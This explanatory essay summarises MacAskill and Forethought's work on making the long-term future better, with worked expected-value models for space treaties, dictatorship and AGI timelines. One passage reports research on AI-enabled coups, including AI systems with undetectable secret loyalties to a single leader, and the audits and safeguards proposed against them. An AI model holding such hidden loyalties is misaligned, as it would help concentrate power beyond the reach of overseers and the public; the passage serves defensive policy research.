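One response to this doubt is to choose problems where the better outcome is easier to identify. Preventing dictatorship is probably the best candidate. The Forethought essay argues that people who seek that much power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might, for example, torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator can also ignore opposing arguments. Dictatorship would also prevent people with different moral views from trading with each other. If one person in a million holds the right view, about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion hold it and could bargain for it, while a dictator chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of holding it.

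The series' own model points the other way. Take five factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, so that each averages 0.5. If they are independent, the average of their product is 0.5⁵, or 1/32. If they are fully correlated, a single number U sets all five, and the average is

E[U⁵] = ∫₀¹ u⁵ du = 1/6

That is more than five times as high, although no factor has improved on average. A very good future needs every factor to go well at once, which happens more often when one person's judgement decides them all. Even if the single decision-maker were a worse judge and every factor were 28 per cent lower, the average would still be slightly above 1/32. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but says the terrible record of centralised power is a reason to investigate it further before anyone acts on it.

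The model also has problems. No factor can go below zero, so it leaves out the worst things a dictator might do. About a 12 per cent chance that the dictator would create a future as bad as the best feasible one is good would cancel the whole advantage. A ruler's decisions also needn't be fully correlated, since someone can be right about digital minds and wrong about how many people there should be. If many people shared good information and good advisers, their decisions would be correlated too, so better collective judgement could bring some of the benefit without a dictator.

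Preventing dictatorship therefore still looks good, but work towards that goal may not help. For example, speeding up AI in democracies might stop an autocracy from dominating the world, but MacAskill accepts that many such measures could contribute to an arms race. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that preventing dictatorship is good, and 65 per cent sure that a policy makes dictatorship less likely rather than more. If the two judgements are independent, the net factor is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.24, with most of the discount coming from doubt about the policy.

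### Keeping options open

The other response is to put off decisions that nobody yet knows how to make. In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. MacAskill similarly suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. The limit could instead be a set amount of computation, which might make more sense if AI caused a century's worth of change in a few years. He thinks temporary commitments are especially suitable for AI rights and the use of space, where people don't yet have the wisdom to decide.

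Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a modern precedent. Its members began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Renewal has drawbacks. MacAskill acknowledges that governments and companies might spend enormous resources competing for influence when an agreement came up for renewal. Good agreements would also expire along with bad ones. Jefferson's argument depends on generations replacing one another, which would stop if people became immortal, though MacAskill thinks people should then treat their distant future selves as if they were different people.

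The reviewer adds that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligent AI. An expiry date reduces this risk, but an early treaty might still become the starting point for later negotiations. Delaying AI development can also fail if only some countries agree to it, since a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not.

An expiry clause deliberately raises the hazard rate from step one. The commitment isn't meant to last, so any lasting benefit has to come from better decisions later. People who favour delay are therefore also making a judgement about direction, because they assume that later decision-makers will be better than today's. Later decision-makers will probably know more, but MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic now than one should expect if history were run again, which is a reason to fear that power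 will be less widely shared later. If one country had become dominant by the time a 20-year agreement on space expired, that country could write the next one by itself.

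## Step three: compare the work with what else could be done now

A project can have a lasting good effect and still be a poor use of the next few years. Other work might do more good, or AI systems might soon do the same work better.

### What to investigate

MacAskill's fifth essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, lists developments that might have predictably path-dependent effects and that need more research:

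- a small group gaining most economic, political or military power
- technology that is very good at persuading people
- commitment technology, such as AGI-enforced treaties
- ways of changing what people want and believe
- lie detectors that are almost never wrong
- the settlement of space
- decisions about which rights AI systems should have
- global governance

For each, he suggests that a researcher quickly assess how high a priority the topic is, work out how society should govern the development, and list concrete interventions, including ones outside policy. He currently values this applied work above more theoretical questions, such as what a good future would look like, because he thinks it is more likely to affect decisions.

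It makes sense to do the quick assessment first, since it takes little time and may show that the other two tasks aren't worth doing. For example, a reliable lie detector could let two countries check that each was keeping a treaty, but it could also let a dictator find disloyal officials. If a few weeks of research didn't show which use would matter more, a detailed governance proposal would be premature.

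Research on AI-enabled coups is already well into the second and third tasks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group with exclusive access to AI that can plan strategy, hack or develop weapons. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises their advice: AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also recommends information security strong enough to limit even senior executives' access. Most of this advice is specific enough for a company or a ministry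 to start on now.

### Starting with today's version of a problem

Few governments are ready to discuss who should own other star systems. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell suggest working on "baby" versions of such problems. AI safety researchers have done this for years. They can't yet study superintelligence, so they develop ways to read the inner workings of present-day models and hope the same methods will help with later ones.

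Asteroid mining raises a small-scale version of the question of who can own star systems. MacAskill and Trammell expect governments to settle rights over asteroids soon, and think the decision could set a precedent for much larger claims. A 2015 American law already lets citizens and companies own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. Forethought notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. MacAskill suggests promoting norms for small-scale use that would also work well at a large scale. Letting the first company to reach an asteroid keep it might do little harm, but the same rule for stars could give most of the galaxy to whoever launched first.

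There are smaller versions of other problems too, such as deciding what values to give current AI systems, or measuring whether AI models make their users better or worse at reasoning. Working on them can also produce useful insights and train people who will be ready when the larger problem arises. The training benefit has the best evidence. MacAskill and Trammell say that field-building is arguably still the main way AI safety work has an impact. The claim about precedent is weaker, because a country with a decisive lead could ignore an old agreement about asteroids.

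### Surviving times Flourishing

To compare this kind of work with preventing catastrophe, MacAskill and Trammell use a model with two factors:

V = S × F

V is the expected value of the long-term future, S is Surviving, and F is Flourishing, expressed as a share of the best feasible future. The model has no separate term for futures after a catastrophe because it treats them as worth roughly nothing. It also assumes that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving later centuries.

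Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, so that V is 8 per cent. Raising S by one percentage point raises V by 0.1 points, and raising F by one point raises it by 0.8 points, which is 8 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare proportional cuts in what is still missing. On that measure the ratio is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36

MacAskill points out that raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all risk of catastrophe this century.

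The ratio depends heavily on the starting estimates. The table uses that example and three other pairs from the supplement, and gives gains in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

| S | F | Gain from cutting the risk by 1% | Gain from cutting the shortfall in F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
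| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on a difference in scale of about 100 times.

They also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, meaning it gets that much less money and skilled work. Most people don't want to die, so they should become willing to spend much more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become clearer. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Hardly anyone cares that much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use.

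Tractability, though, counts against Flourishing, where they guess it is 10 to 100 times lower. It may be hard to get people to care about a problem if they don't already. One company or country can also do less alone. A foundation can pay for a stockpile of protective equipment against pandemics, but rules for space or for AI rights need laws and often treaties.

One of their reasons for optimism is a general argument that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. At 1 per cent per doubling, solving a tenth of the problem takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. At 100 per cent, one doubling solves the whole problem. Most problems that seem at all tractable should fall between these extremes, which are a factor of 100 apart. But a guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable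 than Surviving would then put Flourishing near the bottom of the range, unless Surviving is near the top.

They find recent history more persuasive. A decade ago, work on AI takeover also looked intractable, and they were very sceptical of it, but research and new organisations changed that. This is encouraging, though people are less likely to remember fields that looked hopeless and stayed that way.

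### Why only "the same ballpark"?

If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as MacAskill and Trammell think they roughly do, Flourishing keeps its 100-fold advantage in scale. Yet they conclude only that its priority is at least comparable to that of Surviving, because MacAskill is too unsure about tractability to say more. The figures in their ranges least favourable to Flourishing give 1.9 × 10 ÷ 100, or 0.19, which would make Surviving about five times as good. The most favourable give 9,801 × 100 ÷ 10, which would make Flourishing about 98,000 times as good.

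The factor of 100 may also be too high. Someone choosing between the two kinds of work should compare their expected gains, not average the ratios. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, the average gain is 0.73 points from cutting the shortfall and 0.049 points from cutting the risk, so work on Flourishing is only about 15 times as good. Averaging the ratios instead gives about 2,550. MacAskill suggests in a footnote that the expected ratio could be larger than a person's median estimate if the extreme ratios have a meaningful probability. The first row has the lowest ratio but accounts for most of the expected gain from cutting risk, because it combines the greatest danger with the future most worth saving.

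The model also counts every change in F as an improvement. A net direction factor of 0.2 reduces the 15 to 3, which does make the options roughly comparable. That may deduct too much, since the tractability guess already allows for the unpredictable consequences of early action.

A threefold difference between two broad fields matters less than the differences between projects and people within them. MacAskill and Trammell say that personal fit will often decide which career to choose. They think work on Flourishing suits generalists who are comfortable in a field with few settled methods, take unusual ethical ideas seriously and can move between theory and practical detail. Many others should build skills or savings first, or work on the better-developed problems of survival. Savings could be especially useful because MacAskill and Trammell expect that the foundation Open Philanthropy won't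 want to fund many of these areas.

### Timing

Some of these problems will arise late in an intelligence explosion, when far more AI labour will be available, so work done now is more likely to be irrelevant. Forethought accepts that this often greatly reduces the value of starting early, though a project that loses 90 per cent of its value can still be worth doing.

The discount is much smaller when a problem arises early or an opportunity closes early. A coup could happen before superintelligence is available to help prevent it, and afterwards the plotters might control the superintelligence. An agreement between rivals to share power is easier to reach before anyone has won. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it, but a country that has already won no longer faces that choice. Early work can also change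 how soon people get help from advanced AI and how they use it.

Donors could wait and later pay for AI systems to do the research. MacAskill suggests that they arrange early access to the best models and pay for the computing power to run them on macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about the long-term future. He and Mia Taylor discussed the value of paying for AI labour during an intelligence explosion in Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026). An earlier episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, covers two limits to this plan. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that giving away a great deal of money well may require a sequence of real-world lessons that AI thinking cannot speed up.

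MacAskill and Trammell say that work in the most neglected areas looks comparatively better if AGI is three or more years away, since new fields take years to produce results. Recent forecasts suggest there may be less time than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration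 due to AI.

Suppose a project needs three years and would lose 90 per cent of its value if AGI came first. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of AGI coming first should multiply the project's value by 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.46. If they think the chance is 90 per cent, the multiplier is 0.19. Short timelines therefore count heavily against slowly building a new academic field, but much less against a rule that a company could adopt in six months. They strengthen the case for a safeguard that AGI could preserve once it arrives, because the safeguard would have to survive ordinary politics for less time.

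### A worked comparison

Suppose someone could spend a year on either of two projects. One is to get a clause into a new space law or treaty barring claims to resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. MacAskill credits the idea to Toby Ord and thinks a campaigner might meet little resistance. The other project is to promote safeguards against AI-enabled coups. The figures below are invented to show the method.

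| Factor | Clause on claims beyond the solar system | Safeguards against coups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the mechanism operates | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the effect then lasts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value at stake, as a share of the best feasible future | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shift in the probability of the better outcome | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Timing factor | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Net direction factor | 0.2 | 0.6 |
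| **Product** | **0.0000003** | **0.0000027** |

The safeguards against a coup come out nine times better than the treaty clause. The clause does better on persistence, because star systems may be easy to hold, but it loses more on timing and direction. It is less urgent because the danger of a coup comes sooner and later AI could help to write a better clause. Its direction is also less certain, since a treaty signed now might turn out worse than none, while it is clearer which outcome to prefer in the case of a coup.

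If the clause can only be won now, its timing factor rises to 1 and its product to 0.000003, which puts it slightly ahead. There is some reason to think the opportunity could close. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country might then lock its rivals out of space. A government with that much control would have little reason to accept new limits. But the clause needs a timing factor of at least 0.9 to tie, so whoever is choosing would need to be about 89 per cent sure that the opportunity was closing.

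Work on survival can be compared in the same units. If F is 10 per cent, a project that reduced the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, after discounts for timing and direction, would be worth 0.00001 × 0.1, or 0.000001. That is more than the value of the clause at its original timing factor and less than the value of the safeguards.

A tenfold error in one factor would change any of these rankings, and errors of that size are likely. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the estimate that the choice depends on than for ranking the projects. Here it would be worth spending a few weeks finding out whether the chance to win the clause is about to disappear. The person choosing also has to estimate the chance that the effect lasts on the assumption that the mechanism operates, or the calculation counts the same doubt twice. If the projects need different amounts of time or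 money, that person should compare value per year of work or per dollar.

### Who has used these ideas

Most of the visible use is at Forethought itself. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* says that the group is working on space governance and on evaluating AI character (the traits and dispositions of AI models), and is very interested in automating macrostrategy. All of these appear in some form in MacAskill's series. MacAskill's own choices have followed the same lines. His Forethought author page, *William MacAskill*, lists two articles on AI character and prosocial AI from March 2026, both written with Davidson.

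He explained his interest in AI character in his sixth interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded. He argued that AI systems will advise heads of state, run armies and guide people through moral dilemmas, and that a handful of people at a few companies are deciding how those systems behave. He expects most of the impact to come in the near term, through effects on problems such as concentration of power, but adds that today's designs may set precedents for superintelligence. These reasons fit the test well, but they don't show that he used it to choose the topic.

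The evidence of influence on a few individuals is clearer. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, whose author now works for Forethought, says the series "pretty dramatically changed my mind" about the best thing to do. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader told Moorhouse that they had written a post sorting possible causes according to *How to Make the Future Better*. In neither case did a funder or an outside organisation use the three conditions to choose a project. Many groups work on coups, AI welfare or space law for their own reasons, so their work isn't evidence that anyone has adopted the essay's reasoning.

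### Signs of misuse

Supporters of almost any project can claim that it will affect the far future. If they can't name what would preserve the effect, the claim adds nothing to the case for the project. They may also mistake persistence for importance. A rule for naming star systems might last as long as a rule about who owns them, but almost no value would depend on the naming rule.

The six factors in the worked comparison leave out everything that happens to people in the next few decades, so they are enough for comparing long-run effects but not for deciding what to do. MacAskill says the series doesn't require anyone to maximise the good by whatever means, and that obligations to people alive today still count. Both points count against using the test to excuse a present harm.

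The most dangerous misuse is to conclude that the best way to improve the future is to gain power for oneself or one's own values. Forethought gives several reasons against this. Others can't tell people who want power for good purposes from people who want it for bad ones, so they will distrust and oppose both. Power may also change what people want, or surround them with others who never disagree. People may be wrong about their own motives, since those seeking power for selfish reasons benefit from sincerely believing that their intentions are good. MacAskill doesn't think gaining influence is always wrong, because the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes spent decades building it. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right, such as public argument, and institutions that spread power widely.
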